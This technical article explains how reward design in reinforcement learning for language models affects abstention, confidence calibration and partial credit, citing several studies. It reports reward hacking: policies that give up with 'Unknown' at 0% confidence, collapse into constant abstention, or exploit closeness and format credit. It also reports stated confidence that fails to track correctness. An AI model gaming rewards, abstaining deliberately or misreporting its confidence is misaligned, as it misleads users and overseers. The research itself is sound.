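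They also trained Qwen2.5-7B once. This model was already cautious: when the prompt offered a way to abstain, it answered only about half of the questions it could get right. P again collapsed within ten steps and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900, reaching a median of 1.0 and a mean of 0.65. Recovery is therefore possible, but Jha and colleagues trained for at most 500 steps.

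### Why TruthRL did not collapse

Che and colleagues see no contradiction with TruthRL. In that paper, Wei and colleagues already used a penalty of 1, so turning every penalty into 1 doesn't change their reward. TruthRL's training questions may also have been easy enough, especially with retrieved documents, that answering every question earned more reward than sometimes abstaining. Che and colleagues add that a rising average reward is not evidence against a collapse, because the reward also rises during one.

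The first point is sound, but it applies only to the erased penalty. The second fits the results with documents better than the results without them. On CRAG without documents, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B gave 30.6% correct and 48.1% wrong answers, so answering lost reward on average. After ternary training, it still gave 24.9% correct and 8.7% wrong answers. If the training questions were about as hard as the test questions, the first condition for collapse held, yet the model kept answering. Perhaps its decisions to answer different questions were less closely linked than the theory assumes.

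The results on MedMCQA fit the condition better. Without the option to abstain, the untrained Granite got 46.8% of the questions right, which is above the threshold of 0.375 but below 0.5 and 0.65. Its abstention rates at those three thresholds were 7%, 78% and 100%. Qwen3-4B got 67.5% right, above every threshold in the experiment, and never abstained on more than 41% of the questions. A perfectly rational policy would also abstain more when it knows less, so this agreement does not prove that the same mechanism caused these results. But it suggests a quick check before training that compares the policy's accuracy when it answers everything with the threshold that the rewards set.

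Hard factual questions often fail that check. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 test on which at least 33 of more than 36 leading models would have scored below zero with a penalty of 1.

Their experiments cover one model family and short factual questions, in a mix chosen so that answering everything would lose reward. The model refused with a single designated token, and they have not tested refusals in free text. The proof also leaves out GRPO's clipping and does not fully cover an ordinary language model, which uses the same parameters to decide whether to answer and to write the answer. Che and colleagues would avoid the problem by making the model answer every training question and report its confidence, then applying the threshold only when people use the model.

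## How does the reward change a model's confidence?

If a model answers every question and states how confident it is, each user can decide which answers to trust. A doctor might act only on answers with a stated confidence above 95%, while someone playing a quiz might accept anything above 50%. This works only if the stated confidence is accurate, and a reward for correct answers alone does not train the model to state its confidence accurately.

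### Why a binary reward leaves confidence untrained

Suppose the policy ends each response to the clip problem with an answer and a confidence level. A binary reward depends only on the answer, so "72, 95% sure" and "72, 10% sure" both earn 1. An answer of 96 earns 0 at any confidence level.

Training can still change the stated confidence by accident, because GRPO applies one advantage to every token of a response, including those that state the confidence. Suppose two of eight responses are correct and both state 90% confidence. Of the six wrong ones, three state 90% and three state 60%. Each correct response has an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58.

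- The five responses that state 90% have a total advantage of 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 ≈ +1.73.
- The three that state 60% have a total of −1.73.

The update makes the model more likely to give a confidence of 90%, although only two of the five answers with that confidence are correct. If correct answers tend to come with higher confidence, a binary reward pushes confidence up, and nothing in the reward stops the rise when confidence matches the model's accuracy.

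### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten of them, and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

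For example, suppose a model gives ten answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 5 | 3 (60%) | 0.30 |
| 40% | 5 | 2 (40%) | 0 |

Each bin holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. If the model had given all ten answers 50% confidence, its ECE would be 0, but the confidence wouldn't help a user tell correct answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Uninformative confidence gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the model in the table has an AUROC of 0.6.

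### Evidence of overconfidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a binary reward on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining two passages. The trained model answered 63.0% of the test questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with that accuracy that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would have the same ECE and AUROC.

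The untrained model was badly overconfident too. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.53, and training with the binary reward lowered it, mainly by raising accuracy from 39.7%. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

Part of this rise may come from how the researchers asked for the confidence. They prompted the untrained model to analyse its confidence, while the trained model only had to complete a sentence at the end of its response. When they prompted the trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on the other datasets was 0.39. The experiment clearly shows that a binary reward fails to correct overconfidence, but it is weaker evidence that the reward causes overconfidence.

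*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also reports that RLVR makes models excessively confident in wrong answers. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares several rewards for models that state their confidence during training. On Big-Math, Qwen2.5-3B was more overconfident after training with a reward for correctness alone than with rewards that also scored its stated confidence.

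The effect is not universal. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence on questions it got wrong in three settings. On Natural Questions, the average was 88% when the model answered from memory, 90% when a prompt let it search for documents, and 95% after reinforcement learning with search. On MATH-500, where the tool was a Python interpreter, the figures were 97%, 91% and 89%. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the model finds out about a mistake when its program crashes, whereas a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant.

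### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues' remedy, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts a penalty for inaccurate confidence. If q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

The squared gap is the Brier score of a single answer. The next table shows the reward at several confidence levels, with the average reward for a question the policy gets right 30% of the time.

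| Stated confidence | If correct | If wrong | Average when right 30% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | −0.40 |

The honest 30% earns the most. In general, if the answer is right with probability p, the average reward simplifies to

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the expected reward is highest when the policy's stated confidence matches its chance of being right. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. When q equals p, the expected reward is p², which grows with p. It is 0.09 for an answer that is right 30% of the time and 0.36 for one that is right 60% of the time. The reward therefore gives the policy no incentive to choose a worse answer in order to be more certain about it.

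Unlike a binary reward, RLCR still updates the policy when all eight responses are wrong. A wrong answer with 90% confidence gets a reward of −0.81 and one with 20% confidence gets −0.04, so the policy learns to be less confident.

RLCR's reward is closely linked to the abstention thresholds in the last section. Suppose an examiner draws a threshold t at random and treats any answer with a confidence below t as an abstention, worth 0. Other answers earn 1 if correct and lose t/(1 − t) if wrong, so t is the break-even probability. Tan and colleagues show that when the reward is averaged over thresholds, dishonest confidence never earns a higher expected reward than honest confidence. If the thresholds have a density of 2(1 − t), which makes lower ones more likely, the average is exactly RLCR's reward.

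### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on two datasets. The first was HotpotQA-Modified, which has 20,000 questions with eight paragraphs each. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with one and a third with neither. The second was 15,000 Big-Math problems with numeric answers, which they chose to reduce grading errors.

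The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence between 0 and 1. The comparison also includes a separate classifier of the same size, trained to predict whether the binary-reward model's answers were right. In the table, "other tasks" means six datasets for the models trained on HotpotQA and five for those trained on Big-Math.

| Training data and method | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
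| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA: untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: binary reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Big-Math: untrained | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Big-Math: binary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Big-Math: binary reward and classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
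| Big-Math: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly reduced calibration error on the tasks used for training. The conference abstract of *Beyond Binary Rewards* claims "no loss in accuracy", which slightly overstates the result, since three of the four accuracies are 0.2 to 1.6 points lower than with the binary reward.

On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR's confidence was better calibrated than any alternative's in the table, but still poorly calibrated. Its ECE of 0.21 means its stated confidence differed from the share of correct answers by 21 percentage points on average. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to one question and added up the confidence in each distinct answer, the totals on unfamiliar datasets often exceeded 100%.

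Most of the improvement came from the reward. Without the written analysis of uncertainty, the HotpotQA model had an ECE of 0.09, while the binary-reward model had an ECE of 0.34 even with such an analysis. Leaving out the analysis also cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113.

Damani and colleagues tried to improve the model's analyses in mathematics by first training it on 500 examples written partly by DeepSeek-R1. This lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on other tasks to 0.18, but accuracy on those tasks fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's.

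### How dividing by the standard deviation distorts confidence

A proper scoring rule can still produce overconfidence if the algorithm changes the balance between the rule's rewards and penalties. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes overconfidence in this way. They studied events with uncertain outcomes, where the policy predicts a probability and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

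For example, suppose predictions are scored with the Brier score, an event happens 70% of the time, and a group contains two predictions, 70% and 90%.

| Outcome | Reward for 70% | Reward for 90% | Advantage of 90%, undivided | Advantage of 90%, divided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Happens (70% of the time) | −0.09 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +1 |
| Doesn't happen (30%) | −0.49 | −0.81 | −0.16 | −1 |
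| Average | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.02 | +0.40 |

The 90% prediction should receive a large penalty when it is wrong, but the rewards in that group are also further apart, so dividing by their standard deviation shrinks the penalty. Being wrong then counts no more than being right, and the average advantage changes from slightly negative to strongly positive. The bias grows as predictions become more extreme.

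Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on a simulated task with 20 kinds of event. The model trained with GRPO learned to predict 99% for every kind that happened more than half the time and 1% for the others. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 for training without the division.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from a real biology experiment to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a cell. The ECE was 0.292 with division by the group's standard deviation and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, so anyone tracking only accuracy would have missed the problem. PPO, which doesn't use this division, was also well calibrated.

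In these experiments, every prediction in a group is scored against the same outcome. In RLCR, a group can contain both right and wrong answers, which all share one standard deviation, so the bias may be smaller. Damani and colleagues still removed the division by the standard deviation, and so did Tan and colleagues, mostly by using Dr. GRPO.

### When a wrong answer pays better

RLCR gives equal weight to correctness, c, and the squared gap between c and the model's stated confidence, q. Doubling the weight on the gap to emphasize calibration changes the reward to c − 2(q − c)². For any given answer, the expected reward is still highest when q equals the probability that the answer is correct, but the policy may now get a higher reward by choosing an answer that is certain to be wrong.

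If the policy states a confidence of 30% on the question it gets right 30% of the time, the average squared gap is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Its average reward is then 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09 under RLCR, but 0.30 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 under the doubled rule. If the policy instead writes "Unknown" with a confidence of 0%, the answer is certainly wrong and the confidence is perfectly accurate, so the reward is 0, which is higher than the average reward for answering under the doubled rule.

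The table compares the average rewards for honest confidence with the reward of 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. The log rule gives 1 + ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's confidence.

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Doubled term | Log rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
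| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Giving up earns a higher expected reward than trying when the policy's chance of success is below 50% under the doubled rule, or below about 65% under the log rule. With no correctness reward, giving up earns more on every question the policy isn't certain to get right.

### Conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards avoid this fault. They write f(q) for the reward for a correct answer with confidence q, and g(q) for the reward for a wrong one. They require three properties:

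1. Higher confidence never lowers the reward for a correct answer or raises it for a wrong one.
2. For any answer, stating the true probability earns the highest average reward.
3. With honest confidence, a better chance of being right never earns less.

They prove that, for smooth functions, these properties reduce to two checks. First, at confidence q, a small increase in confidence must lower the reward for a wrong answer by q/(1 − q) times as much as it raises the reward for a right one, which is four times as much at 80% confidence. Second, at zero confidence, the reward for a right answer must be at least as high as the reward for a wrong one.

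Both faulty rules fail the second check. At zero confidence, the doubled rule gives −1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The log rule's reward for a correct answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero. RLCR barely passes, since it gives 0 for either answer at zero confidence. A plain binary reward passes both checks, but Tan and colleagues call it only weakly safe because it doesn't favour honest confidence.

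Qwen2.5-3B was trained with each rule, and the resulting accuracies, given here in percent, were compared. The version of HotpotQA-Modified used in this comparison removes two sources at random from each question. DeepMath-103K contains difficult math problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | Big-Math, hard | DeepMath-103K, hard | Original HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
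| Correctness only | 62.7 | 21.0 | 32.3 | 41.9 | 65.7 |
| RLCR's rule | 63.2 | 20.3 | 31.2 | 39.8 | 65.0 |
| Doubled term | 53.0 | 9.6 | 31.9 | 0.0 | 65.1 |
| Log rule | 20.2 | 2.0 | 27.5 | 0.0 | 64.7 |

On HotpotQA-Modified, the doubled term cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as we would expect if the model gave up on questions it was unlikely to get right. By the end of training, some responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

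Accuracy fell far less on Big-Math. The doubled term lowered it by less than half a point at every level of difficulty, and the log rule lowered it by between 1.5 and 5.6 points, even though the policy solved only about a third of the hard problems. On DeepMath-103K, accuracy fell to nearly zero at every level under both rules.

Tan and colleagues do not establish when a policy will exploit a faulty reward. It may depend on average accuracy. On the original HotpotQA questions, where the harm was small, accuracy was 65.7% under the correctness reward, just above both break-even points. On DeepMath-103K, accuracy was between 39% and 53% at every level, so confident attempts would often have lost reward. This resembles the collapse into constant abstention, in which losses on hard questions also stop the policy from answering easier ones.

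The log rule is usable with a smaller weight. At about a fifth of the original weight, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy stayed close to its accuracy in the correctness-only run on all four datasets. That version is safe only for confidence above 1/203, so Tan and colleagues suggest limiting confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203.

### From overconfident to underconfident

Some safe rewards penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence. Tan and colleagues arrange their rewards along a spectrum, with the correctness-only reward at the overconfident end and RLCR in the middle. A hybrid of the Brier and log rules is at the underconfident end, and it gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one.

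Suppose the policy has a 70% chance of being right. The table shows how much average reward it loses by stating 50% or 90% confidence instead. "Overconfidence-4" is one of the rewards between correctness only and RLCR.

| Reward | Loss from stating 50% | Loss from stating 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| RLCR's rule | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier–log hybrid | 0.047 | 0.130 |

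Rewards nearer the overconfident end of this order mostly produced more overconfident models. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath-103K, where many responses had an invalid format.

An underconfident reward might suit a medical assistant, where a confident mistake does more harm than needless doubt. But the hybrid reward lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on DeepMath-103K by 13 to 20 points compared with rewarding only correctness, even though it passes both checks. A reward that passes them can still be hard to learn from. At a stated confidence of 10%, the hybrid gives 0.105 more for a correct answer than for a wrong one, compared with 0.2 under RLCR and 1 under a binary reward.

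### Keeping a margin for correct answers

RLCR has a milder form of the same weakness. Its reward for a correct answer is 2q higher than for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence, so the difference shrinks to zero as confidence does. A policy that has learned to state 0% on a hard question gets no extra reward for answering it correctly.

Xuan and colleagues met this problem when they trained search agents, models that look up documents before they answer. They tried RLCR's rule, a version with a third of the weight on the squared gap, and a new rule that they call the margin-separated calibration reward:

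- A correct answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²).
- A wrong answer earns −β₂q².

The reward is therefore at least 1 for a correct answer and at most 0 for a wrong one. The table gives accuracy in percent and ECE for three models on Natural Questions (NQ), and for one of them on a checked subset of SimpleQA, which none of the three models trained on.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B, NQ | Qwen3-4B, NQ | Qwen2.5-7B, NQ | Qwen2.5-7B, SimpleQA |
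| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 43.1 / 0.528 | 45.7 / 0.452 | 61.1 / 0.363 | 40.7 / 0.441 |
| RLCR's rule | 22.3 / 0.091 | 28.5 / 0.115 | 65.2 / 0.221 | 24.4 / 0.050 |
| A third of the weight | 44.5 / 0.307 | 44.2 / 0.274 | 67.7 / 0.281 | 40.5 / 0.177 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5 / 0.303 | 45.5 / 0.272 | 69.3 / 0.238 | 40.9 / 0.150 |

RLCR's rule lowered accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and test that Xuan and colleagues tried, sometimes by almost half. It usually had the lowest ECE, but this is misleading because a wrong answer with 0% confidence counts as perfectly calibrated, so a model can lower its ECE without trying to answer correctly. The margin-separated rule kept accuracy about as high as the correctness reward did, or higher, but its calibration errors on NQ were still between 0.24 and 0.30.

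The proof that RLCR rewards the best answer assumes honest confidence, so these losses don't contradict it. If a policy states only 0% or 100%, attempting a question that it gets right 30% of the time earns an average of 0 at 0% confidence and −0.40 at 100%, which is no better than giving up. Damani and colleagues didn't see such losses with Qwen2.5-7B, nor did Tan and colleagues with Qwen2.5-3B. The search tool may explain the difference. The algorithm may too, because Xuan and colleagues say they used GRPO and don't mention removing the division.

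If β₁ and β₂ both equal 0.5, the new rule is the same as RLCR with a third of the weight on the squared gap and every reward multiplied by 1.5. If they differ, honest confidence no longer earns the highest reward, so the rule fails Tan and colleagues' first check. The main choice in all these rewards is the weight λ in c − λ(q − c)².

| λ | Where it comes from | Extra reward for being right, at 0% confidence | At 50% | At 100% |
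| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3 | Xuan and colleagues' reduced weight | 0.67 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | Che and colleagues | 0.50 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 1 | RLCR | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Doubled term | −1 | 1 | 3 |

Che and colleagues recommend a weight below 1 for the same reason. Their remedy for constant refusal is the confidence report, and when they tested it, they gave correctness twice the weight of the squared gap.

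They used the same mixture of easy and hard questions that had made Qwen2.5-1.5B stop answering. This time, coverage, the share of questions it was confident enough to answer, rose from 47% to about 80%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score (lower is better) fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with Qwen2.5-7B ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

In these experiments, Che and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple trained formula, to read confidence from the network's internal state rather than from the model's words, after the model had processed the question. The results support training confidence alongside correctness, but they don't show that a model would learn to write down the same number.

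### Separating the two objectives

Ma and colleagues argue that one reward shouldn't combine accuracy and calibration, because the updates that raise accuracy conflict with those that lower calibration error. Their method, DCPO, separates the two objectives. They report that on mathematics and programming tasks, it matches GRPO's accuracy and has the best calibration of the methods they compared.

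This conflict need not contradict Damani and colleagues' proof, because the proof describes the policy with the highest possible reward and the conflict arises during training towards it. A single reward also gives the answer and the confidence the same advantage, so training may reinforce a poor confidence estimate along with a correct answer.

Tan and colleagues object that Ma and colleagues' reward, which penalises the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, is not a proper scoring rule. If the confidence were compared with single outcomes, this penalty would favour extreme values. A model that is right 70% of the time would have an average difference of 0.30 if it stated 100%, but 0.42 if it honestly stated 70%. Comparing the confidence with an average over many answers largely avoids this problem, but the result then depends on how accurate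 that average is.

### Does stated confidence follow correctness?

All of these methods assume that a model's stated confidence can express how likely its answer is to be right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, questions whether stated confidence normally does this. He had models answer a question and state their confidence, without telling them that a decision would follow. He then showed each model its answer and asked whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know".

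In four models that don't write out their reasoning, including GPT-4o, the stated confidence predicted this later decision better than it predicted correctness. When the models chose from ten verbal labels, the AUROC was 0.05 to 0.26 higher for the decision. Kumaran also measured the probability that each model gave to its chosen option. These probabilities separated correct from wrong answers better than the verbal labels did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.53 to 0.65. They showed no consistent advantage for predicting the decision.

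A model could produce the same gap by withholding its low-confidence answers, even if its confidence were only a poor estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the stated confidence that the option probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would answer or abstain, but it predicted correctness barely better than chance. In Gemma 4, changing the internal activity associated with stated confidence changed how often the model later abstained.

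This is a serious objection to trusting the confidence a model states, but a weaker objection to training the model to state it better. Kumaran studied general-purpose models, not ones trained with RLCR or a similar rule. RLCR compares each stated confidence with whether the answer was right, so it could change what the model reports. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, the AUROC for correctness was 0.69 with RLCR and 0.50 with the binary reward. On unfamiliar tasks it was 0.68 with RLCR, so the model had learned more than to lower its average confidence.

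The same experiment gives Kumaran's argument some support. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the binary-reward model's answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence. It lost that advantage on the unfamiliar tasks, where its AUROC was 0.60, and in mathematics, where it was 0.52. Damani and colleagues point out that a reasoning model usually settles on its answer before writing it, which inflates these probabilities.

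Confidence training also leaves open what the number should mean when the context doesn't settle a question. In the library example, a model could answer "cannot be determined" with 100% confidence or name the grandson with 50% confidence. Tan and colleagues leave that choice to future work. With RLCR's reward, which response scores higher depends on the answer key. If the key is "cannot be determined", the first response earns 1 and the second earns −0.25.

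## Do partial credit and length penalties help?

On hard questions, many groups of sampled answers are all wrong, and the policy learns nothing from them if the reward depends only on final correctness. Designers therefore use reward shaping, which adds other terms to the reward, to separate promising failures from hopeless ones. Some also penalise length to get shorter reasoning, or reward it to get fuller explanations. In the few published comparisons, shaping has brought small gains, no gain or clear losses.

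### Which extra terms are safe?

An added term can change which behaviour earns the most. In a well-known simulation, a cyclist earned reward for moving towards a goal and lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which terms can't cause this. The designer assigns a number φ(s), called a potential, to every state s. When the learner moves from state s to state s′, the safe term adds

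F(s, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less (1 means no discounting). A term of this form never changes which policy is best. Any other added term may change it, unless the designer knows more about the task.

For a language model, the state is the question plus the text so far. Suppose γ is 1 and the potential rises from 0 to 0.3 when a response to the clip problem correctly states May's sales, 24. Writing 24 then earns 0.3. The potential has to return to 0 when the response ends, so ending it subtracts 0.3 and the total is zero. A response that never states 24 also totals zero, so the potential gives credit earlier without changing the final score.

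Ordinary GRPO uses only that final score. A term with the guarantee would add the same amount to the score of every response in the group, so it would cancel when GRPO subtracts the mean. Any shaping term that has an effect in ordinary GRPO, including partial credit, step credit, length penalties and format bonuses, therefore lacks the guarantee. These terms aren't necessarily harmful, but the designer has to check what they reward.

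Checking that a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one is sensible, but it isn't enough when the policy is unsure of succeeding. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and the policy can either attempt an exact calculation, which is right 30% of the time and otherwise earns nothing, or give a rough estimate, which is never exactly right but always earns 0.9. The estimate earns three times as much on average. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) derives a similar result for format bonuses. Even if a correct answer earns the most, the policy tends to exploit the bonus on problems that it rarely solves but can easily format.

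### Credit for a near miss

For numeric questions about videos, *Spatial-Interactor* uses a reward that falls with the relative error. If p is the model's answer and g is the key, the reward is

max(0, 1 − |p − g|/|g|)

with a tiny minimum for the denominator in case the key is 0. If the key is 100, answers of 99, 50 and 0 earn 0.99, 0.5 and 0. Under exact match all three earn 0, and a group that contained only these answers would produce no update. With graded credit, their advantages are +1.22, +0.01 and −1.23.

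The next table adds a correct answer to the group.

| Answer | Exact match: reward | Exact match: advantage | Graded: reward | Graded: advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +0.92 |
| 99 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.99 | +0.89 |
| 50 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.51 |

If the correct answer is 100, graded credit based on closeness rewards 99 almost as much as 100. That is reasonable if the question asks for an estimate, but when it asks for an exact answer, the model earns little extra reward for getting it right.

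Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates tiny differences, as it does with small format bonuses. In a group with only the answers 99 and 98, the advantages are +1 and −1, although the difference may be noise. Exact match would fail both answers, and a tolerance of 2% would pass both.

The formula also favours low guesses. An answer of half the key earns 0.5, while an answer of twice the key earns 0. Suppose the policy assigns equal probability to a distance being 2 or 6 metres. Answering 2 earns 1 if the key is 2 and 0.33 if it is 6, an average of 0.67. Answering 6 earns 0 if the key is 2 and 1 if it is 6, an average of 0.5. Under exact match, both answers would average 0.5.

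### When is a close answer a better answer?

The size of an error is informative when the task is to estimate a quantity. If a camera moved 0.88 metres, a model that answers 0.98 has probably understood the video better than one that answers 3. *Spatial-Interactor* rewards numeric answers by relative accuracy, which is also how its benchmarks score them.

When a wrong answer to an exact problem is numerically close to the correct one, the closeness is often accidental. Suppose partial credit is one minus the relative error. Five people can stand in a line in 120 ways. A policy that calculates 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 earns 0.96 with the wrong method, while one that calculates 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 earns 0.2 after leaving out a single factor. Similarly, the remainder when 1,024 is divided by 1,000 is 24, and an answer of 25 would earn 0.96 even though the remainder has to be even.

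The same fault appears in the clip problem, where the correct answer is 72. A response that overlooks "half" and answers 96 earns 0.67, while one that correctly works out May's sales but stops at 24 earns only 0.33.

There is little evidence on how much the graded reward helps, even on questions that ask for an estimate. In *Spatial-Interactor*, supervised training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on camera displacement from 8.6 to 32.6. GRPO with the graded reward then raised it to 33.5, averaged over three runs. The study did not include a run with an exact-match reward for comparison.

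### Orderings and answers with several parts

When a question asks for the order of events, a designer can reward the share of pairs that the response puts in the right order. Sadhu and Cooper did this for a task where the model had to put shuffled parts of a video back in order. Their reward is (τ + 1)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation, the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered ones, divided by the total number of pairs. The table shows the reward when the correct order is A, B, C, D.

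| Answer | Pairs in the right order | Rank credit | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C, D | 6 of 6 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C, B, D | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 0 |
| B, C, D, A | 3 of 6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B | 1 of 6 | 0.17 | 0 |
| D, C, B, A | 0 of 6 | 0 | 0 |

An order that the parser can't read earns zero. Pairs with a missing item count as wrong, because otherwise a policy could earn full credit by naming only the two events it was most likely to order correctly.

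Rank credit makes the largest difference at the start of training. If a policy orders four items at random, exact match gives all eight responses in a group zero 71% of the time, whereas rank credit nearly always gives some responses higher scores than others. A random order earns 0.5 on average, but this does no harm by itself because GRPO subtracts the mean. Sadhu and Cooper don't compare rank credit with exact match, so how much it helps is unknown.

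Some questions have several answer fields. One question in *Spatial-Interactor* asks for a camera's displacement, its turn and the length of its path, with separate options for each. The reward is the average accuracy over the fields, so getting two of the three right earns 0.67. With four options per field, a random guess has a 1 in 64 chance of getting every field right but a 58% chance of getting at least one right.

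Averaging works well when each field could be its own question, but less well when the fields depend on one another. If a problem asks for the x and y that satisfy two equations, a pair with only x correct is not a solution, and x may be correct by luck. GRPO also gives the whole response one advantage, so if most responses in a group get two fields right, a response with only one right is penalised throughout, including the correct part.

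### Credit for intermediate steps

Qasim and colleagues tested partial credit on differentiation problems. Their extended reward gave 1 for a correct derivative and 0.1 for a boxed answer, plus 0.2 for naming the right calculus rule, 0.3 for using the solution to an easier subproblem and 0.1 for each correct intermediate step. The last three terms raised Qwen3-1.5B's accuracy from 78.6% to 79.6%, adding 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 points respectively.

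The test set had 100 problems, so the gain was one problem. In the same experiments, ordering the training problems from easy to hard gave 9.4 points more than a random order.

The extended reward can also rank a wrong answer above a correct one. If the step credit has no cap, a boxed wrong answer with the right rule, a subproblem's solution and six correct steps earns 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.2, while a boxed correct answer with no working earns 1.1.

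Liu and Xie (2026), in *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning*, chose their weights to rule this out. Their policy receives a problem already divided into subproblems and writes a small Python function for each one that needs code. The grader runs and tests the functions, then checks the final answer. If that answer is wrong, the credit for working code falls to a quarter.

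| What earns the reward | Maximum if the answer is correct | Maximum if it is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid tags and the expected function names and inputs | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Code that runs, passes its tests and fits the other parts | 1.80 | 0.45 |
| Program output that matches the stated answer | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A stated answer that matches the key | 1.50 | 0 |
| Total | 4.30 | 1.45 |

A readable correct answer earns 0.10 for its tags and 1.50 for matching the key, so it gets at least 1.60 and always scores higher than a wrong one. Without the cut to a quarter, a wrong answer could earn 2.80.

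The tests matter because a program can run without error and still be wrong. Liu and Xie constructed an example from a probability problem about common factors, whose correct answer is 265/357. A program that ignores the difference between even and odd numbers runs and outputs 6/7, which matches the stated answer. A test of the even case catches the mistake. Relative-error credit would have given 6/7 a reward of 0.85.

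The ranking holds for the reward of a whole response. Liu and Xie also normalise the rewards for each function separately and apply the result to that function's text, so a good function in a wrong response can still have a positive advantage. This is useful for learning the steps, but the ranking then doesn't hold for every token.

The cut to a quarter also has less effect than it seems to. If every answer in a group is wrong and the responses differ only in their credit for working code, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of a quarter. The cut matters only in groups that contain a correct answer, where it keeps the credit for good steps small relative to the reward for a correct result.

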